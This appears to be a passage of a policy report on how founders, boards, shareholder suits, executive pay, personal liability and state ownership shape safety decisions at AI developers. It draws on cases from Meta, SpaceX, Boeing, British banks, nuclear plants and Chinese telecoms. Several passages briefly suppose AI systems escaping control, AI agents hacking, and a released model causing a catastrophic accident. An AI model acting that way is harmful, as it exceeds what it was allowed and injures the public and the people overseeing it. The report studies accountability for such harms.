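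Musk's figures are less certain because they changed between filings. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported in April that he had about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. InvestingLive (2026) reported that a May filing gave him 85.1% of the votes, and its figures imply that he held about half the stock. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) says the June version gave him more than 82% of the votes after the offering.

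### Who could dismiss the founders?

OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 because he had no power to dismiss the board. Meta's directors have the same legal right to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace them. Some of them already depend on his votes for their seats. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the May 2026 election without his votes, assuming he had supported every director, and John Elkann's support fell from 82.7% to 44.6%, short of a majority. Elkann had missed many meetings, which may explain his unpopularity with other shareholders.

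SpaceX's directors have less power than Meta's. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives holders of its ten-vote Class B shares the right to elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. He controls that vote, and investors have objected that he can be fired only if he votes against himself, Fortune (2026) reports. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal right to remove a chief executive.

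Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and has less than 1% of the votes. Page and Brin could therefore have him replaced for taking too many risks or too few.

### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tried for years to put someone other than Google in charge of its most powerful technology. Google bought the small London company in 2014, reportedly for £400 million. DeepMind's founders, including its current head, Demis Hassabis, made the sale conditional on an ethics board. Google never said who sat on it. In 2019 the Economist's magazine, 1843, reported that a signed agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed it.

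DeepMind's health business had more open oversight. From 2016, a panel of outsiders reviewed its work with British hospitals and published annual reports. Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over the health team, and the panel ended.

The founders also wanted a separate legal structure for the whole laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered one used by nonprofits, among other ideas, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told staff that spring the talks had ended. Instead, an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the laboratory's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

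DeepMind's founders had sold all their shares before they negotiated for independence, and they relied on Google to pay for their research. They could threaten to leave, but they had no vote or veto. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position when investors wanted to end its control, because it still held that control and two attorneys general were supervising it.

### Would other shareholders be more careful?

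Recent votes at Meta and Alphabet suggest that giving every share one vote, as Microsoft and Amazon already do, would make less difference to safety than one might expect. It might still help if founders are the obstacle.

Shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at a company's annual meeting, but most are only requests, which the board may ignore even if they pass. The next table gives the results of several proposals from 2026, along with estimates that leave out the founders' votes at Meta and all ten-vote shares at Alphabet. The estimates assume that those shareholders voted as the board recommended. The official counts for Meta are from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the Alphabet figures are from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

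| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: assess how AI chatbots affect data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: end the unequal voting structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
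| Alphabet: make AI oversight a formal duty of the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Other shareholders clearly want more power, but most of them did not vote for any of the AI proposals. None of these proposals was about catastrophic accidents, so the votes provide little evidence of how shareholders would respond to a serious warning. The proposal that came closest to addressing such accidents, about Alphabet's audit committee, received the least support.

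Alphabet's board opposed that proposal partly because it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once that year. Its listed duties cover legal, policy, reputational and operational risks but do not mention AI by name. Even so, the request for more oversight may have had some influence on the board before the vote.

The founders' votes also affect which proposals can return to the ballot. Under US securities rules, a company can usually leave a proposal off later ballots if it received less than 5% the first time. The audit committee proposal had an estimated 11.5% support among other shareholders, but the rule uses the official result of 3.7%, which includes the founders' votes.

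### The case for founder control

Founders who cannot lose their jobs can accept a loss that other investors would not. The two small funds that helped force out Danone's chief executive could not have done the same to Zuckerberg. Alphabet's board similarly defends the company's voting structure, saying it provides strategic flexibility.

In the hypothetical release decision, waiting cost shareholders $2 billion. A founder with 13.5% of the stock would lose $270 million, which a very rich person can afford, and nobody could dismiss them for waiting. Anthropic's founders, who have a special voting share, make a related argument for founder control. The Straits Times reports that the company told investors it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, partly to keep computing power for safety work. But Anthropic made that choice before the special share existed, so it is weak evidence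 that founders need a majority of the votes.

But the same protection covers a founder who wants to hurry. Zuckerberg could release the model in the example as easily as he could hold it back, and Musk has already given up xAI's public-benefit status. CII (2026), an association of large American investors, warned that buyers of SpaceX's ordinary shares would have little or no say in how the company is run. Founders can also change over the decades they hold their shares. Founder control makes safety depend heavily on one or two people, while dispersed ownership makes it depend on investors who have so far shown limited interest in AI risk.

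A time limit would preserve some of the advantage. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* would have phased out the ten-vote shares over a suggested seven years. Page and Brin would have had to vote for it for it to pass.

### The duty of oversight

Directors can face some lawsuits even when a founder controls the shareholder vote. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the central risks of the business. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either failure counts as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse them from paying damages.

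For two decades, these claims almost never survived a motion to dismiss. That changed in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made and nearly ran out of money. Its managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussions of the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass such warnings on to it. Blue Bell argued that it followed government food rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors themselves had to try to monitor a risk that was "mission critical", and it let the suit go ahead. The parties reportedly settled for $60 million.

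Boeing's directors lost a similar motion in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery found that, on the facts alleged, no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to make their own claims.

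In January 2023 the same court ruled that executives also owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area of work. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The ruling matters for AI because a head of safety or research would normally hear a warning long before a director does. But the suit failed two months later. The judge found that the directors had responded to the problem, and he left the board to decide whether to sue the former executive.

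Controlling founders can also face such suits. Meta shareholders sought $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders, accusing them of failing to make the company keep a privacy agreement with regulators. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

### Would severe AI risk count?

A court would probably accept that a severe AI accident is a central risk for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is AI. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, which made it easy to argue that food safety was critical. That argument is harder to make for Alphabet, which earns more than half of its revenue from search advertising, or for SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

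The harder problem is that successful shareholder claims against directors usually involve a company that broke the law or neglected a heavily regulated danger. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law or that the directors acted in bad faith. Shareholders could face the same difficulty if an AI system got out of control. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act helps because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Directors who knew their company was ignoring its framework would be much easier to sue.

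The duty also leaves the final decision to the board, so directors who discuss regular safety reports and then honestly decide to release a system that causes a disaster have met the duty. Any damages compensate only the company. In the hypothetical case, a suit could seek some of the $100 billion that the accident cost the developer, but none of the $900 billion that it cost everyone else.

The duty may therefore help most by getting bad news to the board. This works only if staff recognise the news as bad, which OpenAI's engineers at first did not do in 2026.

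These rules apply to companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Meta. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought in its listing, a 3% stake would be worth $52.5 billion. CII also points to a SpaceX bylaw on arbitration, which can keep disputes out of public courts.

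### What made Meta change

The strongest recent evidence for outside pressure concerns children's use of Instagram and Facebook. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. In May 2026, a coalition of faith-based and other investors warned that Meta would have to pay any damages in the pending child-safety cases from its own funds (ICCR, 2026). Later that month, a proposal for a report on linking executives' pay to child safety received 3.4% of the shareholder vote, or an estimated 11.1% without Zuckerberg's shares.

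Three months later, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its products. Twenty-nine state attorneys general had sued in 2023, and Meta settled in the second week of a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the settlement covers 48 states. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) adds that Meta will block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Outside auditors will regularly test how well the company detects children's ages.

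The $18 billion settlement was modest for a company of Meta's size. Spread over ten years, it is about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta's share price rose on the day of the settlement. But four of the states had been seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Schwartz in *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal*. The possibility of a verdict that large gave Meta a stronger reason to settle than any shareholder proposal could.

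Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, praised the age checks because they have measurable goals and independent tests. He was more critical of the rest of the agreement, because it "allows Meta to define harm" and does little about what Instagram recommends to teenagers. An AI developer that settled a safety case could similarly accept a rule with measurable goals but keep control of harder judgments, such as what counts as harm.

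The settlement also includes an unusual condition about competitors. Meta will pay 70% of the money regardless, and the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat agree to make payments of their own and adopt stricter limits. AI developers also worry about slowing down alone, and a settlement with one of them could include a similar condition.

The states needed three years of litigation, and they built their case on harm that had already happened to large numbers of children. Litigation is slow but workable for correcting a product that does its damage gradually. A sudden AI catastrophe, however, might do irreparable damage before the first case reached court.

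## Do vetting, pay and personal liability make executives take safety seriously?

Governments and companies can also vet individual executives before they take office, change how their pay works, and punish them personally afterwards. Banks, drilling companies and nuclear power stations have tried one or more of these measures. Their experience suggests that such rules work well for establishing who was responsible and for punishing dishonesty. There is much less evidence that they make honest executives more careful about rare disasters, and a badly designed bonus can make them less careful.

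### How Britain vets senior bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and now covers most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat their customers.

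Under the rules described in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a bank must check that a candidate for chief executive, finance chief or chair of its risk committee is fit for the job, and then get a regulator's approval. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the parts of the business they are responsible for, and a regulator can fine or ban those who don't. The bank itself certifies every year that less senior staff who could still do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

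At OpenAI, a similar statement would have named the person who answered for the pauses in training in the summer of 2026.

It is hard to tell how many unsuitable people the vetting keeps out. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, because a firm can withdraw a candidate who seems likely to fail. Firms may have withdrawn some of the 98 for unrelated reasons, and some weak candidates may never have applied.

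### Has it made bankers more careful?

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The PRA itself advised caution about the results because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of those firms. A more persuasive, independent survey of bank employees found that 58% agreed in 2016 that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66% agreed in 2019. But the survey covered more employees by 2019, so the two groups were not identical.

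None of these figures measures whether banks take fewer dangerous risks. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the PRA says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, which describes people's opinion of the regime more than its effects.

Penalties have been rare. *Reference Case Number*, the Financial Conduct Authority's reply to a freedom of information request, covers 30 investigations into senior managers that the regulator had closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) contrasts this with the FCA chief executive's aim that only a third of cases should end without action. The FCA's chair admitted that the regulator used to investigate almost every case that came in, so many of the 28 may have been weak from the start.

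Most of the executives the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) punished in 2026 had lied. It banned one chief executive and fined him £489,000 for falsifying documents while trying to buy a bank, according to the FCA's *CEO banned for false and misleading statements*. It banned another executive and fined him £269,333 for secretly acting as a paid front man for a disqualified director, according to HSF Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026).

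Bad management is harder to punish than lying. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA fines and bans former SVS Securities CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who let his firm put customers' pension savings into high-risk products. The FCA fined him £56,400 under older rules, seven years after he left. An AI executive who honestly misjudged a model would be more like him than like the two who lied.

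The regime could still work without many penalties. The PRA uses it mainly in routine supervision, where officials ask which senior manager will fix a problem and by when. A manager who expects those questions has a reason to deal with the problem first, and enforcement figures would not include such cases. In 2019, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

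### What Britain wants to keep

The British government now wants to halve the burden of the regime. Many firms told it that the annual certificate had become a formality, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). In October 2026 the FCA and the PRA proposed abolishing certification, which covers about 139,000 people. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA estimates that complying with the whole regime costs £434.5 million a year and expects the changes to cut this by about 53%.

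Under proposed UK reforms, regulators would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Firms would only have to notify regulators of appointments to several other posts, which National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) says include the chair of the risk committee and the head of internal audit. This would be a poor rule to copy for AI developers, where the equivalent posts include the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Some lawyers fear that the change could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027.

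### Why a bonus can draw effort away from safety

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which a person divides their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding one task gives the employee a reason to spend less time on the others. If an important task can't be measured, the employer may therefore do best by paying a fixed salary, even though a bonus would get more of the measurable work done.

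Suppose an engineering manager has four blocks of time a week to divide between product work, which the company can measure, and searching for dangerous flaws, which it can't. She takes pride in both, so the first block she spends on either task gives her satisfaction worth $400 to her, the second $300, the third $200 and the fourth $100.

| Bonus for each block of product work | Blocks she spends on product work | Blocks she spends on safety | Satisfaction plus bonus |
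|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | $1,400 |
| $150 | 3 | 1 | $1,750 |
| $350 | 4 | 0 | $2,400 |

With a $150 bonus, a third block of product work brings her $350, more than the $300 from a second block of safety work. With a $350 bonus, even the fourth block of product work brings her $450, more than the $400 from the first block of safety work. She works equally hard and cares equally about safety in every row.

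Adding a safety bonus helps only if the company can measure the right thing. A bonus based on the number of flaws an executive reports would reward finding many trivial ones. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing tasks between different people, so that those whose work is hard to measure can have a fixed salary. For an AI developer, this would mean separate safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. It would not solve the problem for the chief executive, who has to weigh safety against the release date.

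### Safety bonuses in practice

In April 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its statistical measures, which tracked the rate and potential severity of incidents, and it paid executives part of their safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to the victims' families. Measures of frequent, minor accidents can improve while the risk of a catastrophe grows, and an AI developer that rewarded executives for a low number of incidents could make the same mistake.

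Research findings are mixed on the value of bonuses tied to broader social and environmental goals. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that large American companies that adopted these bonuses later cut emissions and focused more on the long term. But companies choose whether to adopt them, and those that do may already have been planning to improve.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are much more critical. They examined the 2020 pay of chief executives at the large American companies in the S&P 100, about half of which used such goals. Most of the goals covered only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so under the multitask model they could harm everyone else. In almost all cases, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the goals were demanding, and a board that is friendly with its chief executive can use an easy goal to pay them more. This evidence covers how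 companies design and disclose the bonuses, not how the bonuses affect behaviour. Still, a vague "AI safety" target would be open to both objections.

Microsoft is one of the clearest examples of a large AI company tying executive pay to safety, although its scheme covers cybersecurity and not the release of dangerous models. In 2024, after a US government review criticised its security, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to consider the security failures when setting his pay, and the board cut his cash bonus by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year, to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards.

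In the hypothetical release decision, a chief executive with 1% of the company gained $20 million by not waiting. A pay cut the size of Nadella's would not have changed that choice. Bonuses matter even less to founders such as Mark Zuckerberg or Dario Amodei, whose shares are worth billions. Bonuses have more influence on hired executives, unless the company also gives them stock awards that reward speed.

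### Taking the money back

Delaying bonuses can partly make up for poor measurement. British banks must pay senior staff part of their bonus years later, which allows time for hidden damage to emerge. They can cancel the unpaid part and, if necessary, "claw back" money they have already paid. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), firms reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus. But the PRA could not show that the senior managers regime had made such cuts more common.

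American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule applies to Anthropic now that it has listed, but it covers only financial results. If a company paid a bonus for passing a safety test and the test later proved worthless, the executives could keep the money unless company policy said otherwise.

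A clawback is most useful after a near miss, when the company still exists and the sum is large enough to matter to the executive. After an accident that caused a trillion dollars in damage, losing a few million would make little difference.

### Signing for the facts

Since 2002, US law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Signing makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance, so they often have subordinates sign for their own parts of the accounts, which makes executives more likely to hear about problems.

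Prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud.

Certification works better for facts than for forecasts. A chief executive could honestly certify that the company had run every test in its published safety framework, and that the board had received the results and a list of known incidents, but not that a model will never cause a disaster. Such a list of incidents could have alerted OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee before the attack on Hugging Face.

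### Grades in front of fellow chief executives

American nuclear operators also used peer pressure. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the institute in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

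INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5. At a private annual meeting, the chief executives learn how one another's plants have done. Rees found that this embarrassed the heads of poor performers in front of the people whose respect they most wanted. A plant with a bad grade also pays more for insurance.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, embarrassment was not enough to make the company replace its leaders until the federal regulator closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

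Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the decades after INPO's creation. Regulators also tightened their rules and operators gained experience, so INPO does not deserve all the credit.

AI developers also fear that one company's accident could bring restrictions on everyone, but the system would be harder for them to run. Nuclear plants do much the same job with familiar technology, and in INPO's early years most belonged to regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a frank inspection could reveal their trade secrets. Cooperation may also raise questions under competition law. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has rejected exempting AI companies from that law and any further "colluding" between them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable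 for Hacking*.

### How long should an overseer stay?

An inspector, auditor or director needs time to understand a company, but may become too friendly with its managers during that time. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that under a similar rule in China, auditors made more corrections to draft accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners seem to become more careful when they know that someone else will soon look at their files, and newcomers notice things their predecessors missed. But a study of American companies by Barri Litt and colleagues found lower-quality financial reports in the first two years after a change of partner, which suggests that a new partner's inexperience can outweigh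 the benefit of a new perspective.

Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that company performance similarly rose with outside directors' average time on the board up to a point, then fell. This is a correlation and concerns profits, not safety. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years' service as a reason to doubt a director's independence. Governments that rotate the heads of state-owned companies face the same trade-off.

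Overseers of AI developers should probably serve fairly long, non-renewable terms. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so replacing overseers every two or three years would waste scarce knowledge. If Anthropic's trustees served a single six-year term instead of renewable one-year terms, with one or two leaving each year, they would have time to learn and no reason to please anyone to stay in office.

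### Proposals for AI executives

Proposals to make AI executives personally liable became more prominent in autumn 2026. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives who knowingly put the public at risk should personally face legal consequences, as well as any penalties for their companies. By 1 October, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

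Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of it. MeriTalk reports Murphy as saying that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The words "had reason to know" matter because a rule that punished only actual knowledge would reward executives for not finding out what their agents could do. By contrast, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make the company pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect. Victims could recover up to the value of the company's assets, but an executive might lose only the value of their shares.

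The threat of prison can deter executives who are too rich to be troubled by a fine. But it is hard to decide which precautions count as "reasonable". There is no accepted standard for how often a model must refuse prohibited requests for help with hacking, and a jury that knew about a later attack might find any rate below 100% inadequate. Executives could more easily comply with a duty to run specified tests and report the results, but they could meet that duty even if the model was dangerous.

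British financial regulators asked whether banks' use of AI needed its own prescribed responsibility, a duty assigned to a named senior manager. The feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, so existing senior managers answer for AI in their own areas. This makes sense for a bank that uses AI in many departments. A single named person would be easier to justify at a frontier developer, where one decision can release the same model to millions of people.

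Personal liability might lead able people to refuse a post. Before the British regime began, some feared that it would deter outsiders from senior jobs in finance, and the PRA later heard concerns that firms might avoid risk by choosing candidates who resembled their predecessors. The PRA also found that the initial nervousness had faded, but it did not count the people who never applied, and candidates usually faced only a remote chance of a fine. A head of safety who risked prison but had no power to stop a release would be wise to decline the job, and the people who accepted might be those who worried least about the risk.

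## How do governments appoint and rotate the heads of state-owned companies?

A government that owns a company can choose its leaders instead of vetting or fining them from outside. China's Communist Party picks the heads of the largest state-owned enterprises and moves them between rival companies. Norway's government appoints boards, which choose the chief executive, and Singapore adds a check by its elected president. When Chinese officials' careers depended on accident deaths, they responded strongly, though partly by changing the figures. A state owner will use these powers for safety only if it wants safety, and state-controlled AI companies have so far talked mainly about growth.

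### How the party chooses

About 100 large national companies in China answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that acts as their owner. SASAC appoints the heads of about half. The Communist Party's Organization Department selects the chairman and general manager of each of the rest, including the three big telecom operators. The department also manages senior careers throughout the government, universities and state business. Its officials interview a candidate's colleagues, consult the party's anti-corruption investigators and send a name to the party leadership for approval. The company's managers then hear the decision at a meeting, and the boards of any listed subsidiaries complete the formalities.

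Accounts of the same appointment can differ because the party makes the choice, while state bodies and company boards give it legal effect. When the heads of all three Chinese telecom operators changed in August 2015, Gao and Chan (2015), in *Telecom leadership changes trigger reform speculation*, attributed the new appointments to China's Cabinet. *Ringing in the changes at China's telcos* (2015), an AFP report in Business Standard, said the party could shuffle the heads of major state companies "at will".

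SASAC also grades each company from A to D, annually and over three-year terms, mainly on financial results and government priorities such as research. The grade affects executives' pay and can influence their next job. SASAC can lower the grade if the company was responsible for a serious accident, so safety counts mainly as a penalty after something has gone wrong.

Under party rules adopted in 2019, one person normally serves as both party secretary and chairman of the board, and the general manager is usually the deputy party secretary. The party committee must discuss major business decisions before the board or the managers make them. If a state-owned AI developer treated the release of a powerful model as a major decision, the chairman would take it first to the party committee and then to the board. He would lead both, so neither would be much of an independent check on him. However,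 the Organization Department could replace him within days, a power that nobody has over Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

### Swapping the heads of rival companies

The Chinese state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which compete for the same customers. Their leaders have been moving between the three companies for more than twenty years.

| Year | Main moves |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Executives from Unicom, Mobile and Telecom each took a top post at one of the other two companies |
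| 2015 | The chairmen of Telecom and Unicom swapped jobs, and a former vice-minister at the telecom regulator took over Mobile |
| 2019 | Telecom's chairman, Yang Jie, moved to Mobile |
| 2025 | Unicom's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, replaced Yang at Mobile, and a deputy head of the broadcasting regulator took over Unicom |
| 2026 | Unicom's general manager, Jian Qin, became chairman of the new National Data Group |

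The carriers also exchange executives below the top job. Yicai's *Executives Swap Places at China's State Telecom Carriers, Sources Say* describes a swap of senior executives between China Mobile and China Telecom in 2020. Some changes have an ordinary cause, such as retirement. Caixin's *China Mobile Names China Unicom Chief as New Chairman* (2025) reports that Yang had reached the mandatory retirement age.

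Shine's *Telecom reshuffle with eye on innovation* reported that the 2015 exchange was meant to speed up reform and encourage innovation in a sluggish market. Others suspected the government was preparing a merger, which never happened. Rotation can also move talent from a stronger company to a weaker one. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China Mobile names former regulator new chairman* thought the 2015 changes were good for Unicom, bad for Telecom and neutral for Mobile. All three had listed subsidiaries with private shareholders, who had little say in the changes.

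Many observers of the 2004 exchange thought the government wanted to calm a price war. A leader who may soon run the rival company has less reason to ruin it. Rotation could weaken a race between AI developers in the same way, since the head of one laboratory would gain less from beating another that they expected to lead next. But rotation could also help companies collude against their customers, and it requires one owner with power over all the competitors. A common owner can also get companies to cooperate in other ways. Telecom and Unicom share more than 1.54 million 5G base stations, which Telecom's president says has saved $56.5 billion in investment, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom outlines AI-driven transformation strategy* (2026).

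### Does rotation prevent collusion?

The argument for rotation is that people who work together for years come to trust each other enough to exchange improper favours. Klaus Abbink tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could bribe another player acting as a public official. When he changed the pairs every round, players offered smaller bribes and the officials made fewer harmful decisions in return. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the players were strangers with small sums at stake, so it doesn't show how often a government should move its executives.

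Collusion can lead to deaths. Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie found that deaths in Chinese coal mines increased when the central government handed control of mines to the provinces, where officials and mine managers could collude more easily. Rotation might have helped by breaking up those relationships, but they studied decentralisation, not rotation.

Rotation's effect on performance is harder to isolate. Jun Zhang and Yuan Gao found that Chinese provinces tended to grow faster under governors who had come from elsewhere, but the party may have sent its ablest people to provinces with good prospects. Economic growth is also a poor guide to safety, because an official who ignores accident risks may increase growth for a while.

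A leader who expects to move soon has less reason to prevent slow-developing disasters. Suppose skipping some safety work saves money now and creates a 1% chance of a disaster in each of the next ten years. A leader who stays all ten years has almost a 10% chance of being in charge when it happens, compared with 2% for one who leaves after two. Chen ran Unicom for less than two years before he moved to Mobile.

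Punishing former leaders could correct this. Chang Xiaobing left Unicom for Telecom in the 2015 swap and came under investigation four months later, according to Fortune's *China Telecom Chairman Is Under Investigation* (2015). A court later sentenced him to six years in prison for bribery. His departure may have made it easier for investigators to question his former subordinates, but there is no public evidence that he was moved for that reason. Bribery is also much easier to trace to one person than a safety decision that several successive leaders could have reversed.

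China's rotation also poses a risk to safety because it sometimes moves regulators into top company jobs. Three of the people appointed in these reshuffles came from government bodies that oversaw telecoms, broadcasting or data. The most recent is Chen Ronghui, who was deputy head of the National Data Administration until he became general manager of the National Data Group in October 2026, Tencent News (2026) reports. A former regulator knows what inspectors look for and why it matters, but officials who hope to run a company one day have a reason to avoid antagonizing it while they oversee it.

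### Keeping the government at arm's length

Other governments try to separate ownership from management. The leading international standard is a set of non-binding guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD adopted the first version in 2005 and last revised the guidelines in May 2024 (OECD, 2024).

Under the guidelines, the government decides why it owns a company and publishes its objectives. It chooses board members through a transparent, merit-based process. The board sets the strategy within those objectives, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Ministers do not interfere in day-to-day management, and neither they nor heads of government sit on boards. A separate body regulates the company so that the officials who want it to earn money do not also inspect it.

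In an OECD review of 42 jurisdictions, the boards of state-owned companies often set strategy and monitored senior managers, but less often chose the chief executive. A board without that power can object to a dangerous plan but can't replace a chief executive who insists on it. Still, the OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises* concludes that efforts to protect boards from ad hoc political intervention have generally worked, though more remains to be done.

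Norway comes close to the model. Its government tells each company whether its goal is the highest possible return over time or the efficient delivery of a public policy. In companies that also have private shareholders, such as the oil producer Equinor and the telecom operator Telenor, the state votes at the general meeting like any other shareholder. Civil servants in the responsible ministry assess the boards. Members of the government do not sit on the boards, and each board hires its company's chief executive.

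Norwegian ministers can still act when they lose trust in a board. In October 2015 the industry minister, Monica Mæland, said she no longer had confidence in Telenor's chairman, Svein Aaser, because he had not told her all he knew about suspected corruption at VimpelCom, a foreign company partly owned by Telenor, and he resigned. OpenAI's board had a similar complaint about Sam Altman in 2023, but Telenor's staff and suppliers had no comparable reason to resist, because replacing a part-time chairman disrupts a company much less than dismissing a famous chief executive.

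The board of Temasek, Singapore's main state investment company, cannot appoint or remove a director or the chief executive unless the country's president agrees. Voters elect the president separately from the government, for a six-year term. A council of advisers gives the president an opinion on each appointment, and if the president refuses against the council's advice, Parliament can override the refusal with a two-thirds majority.

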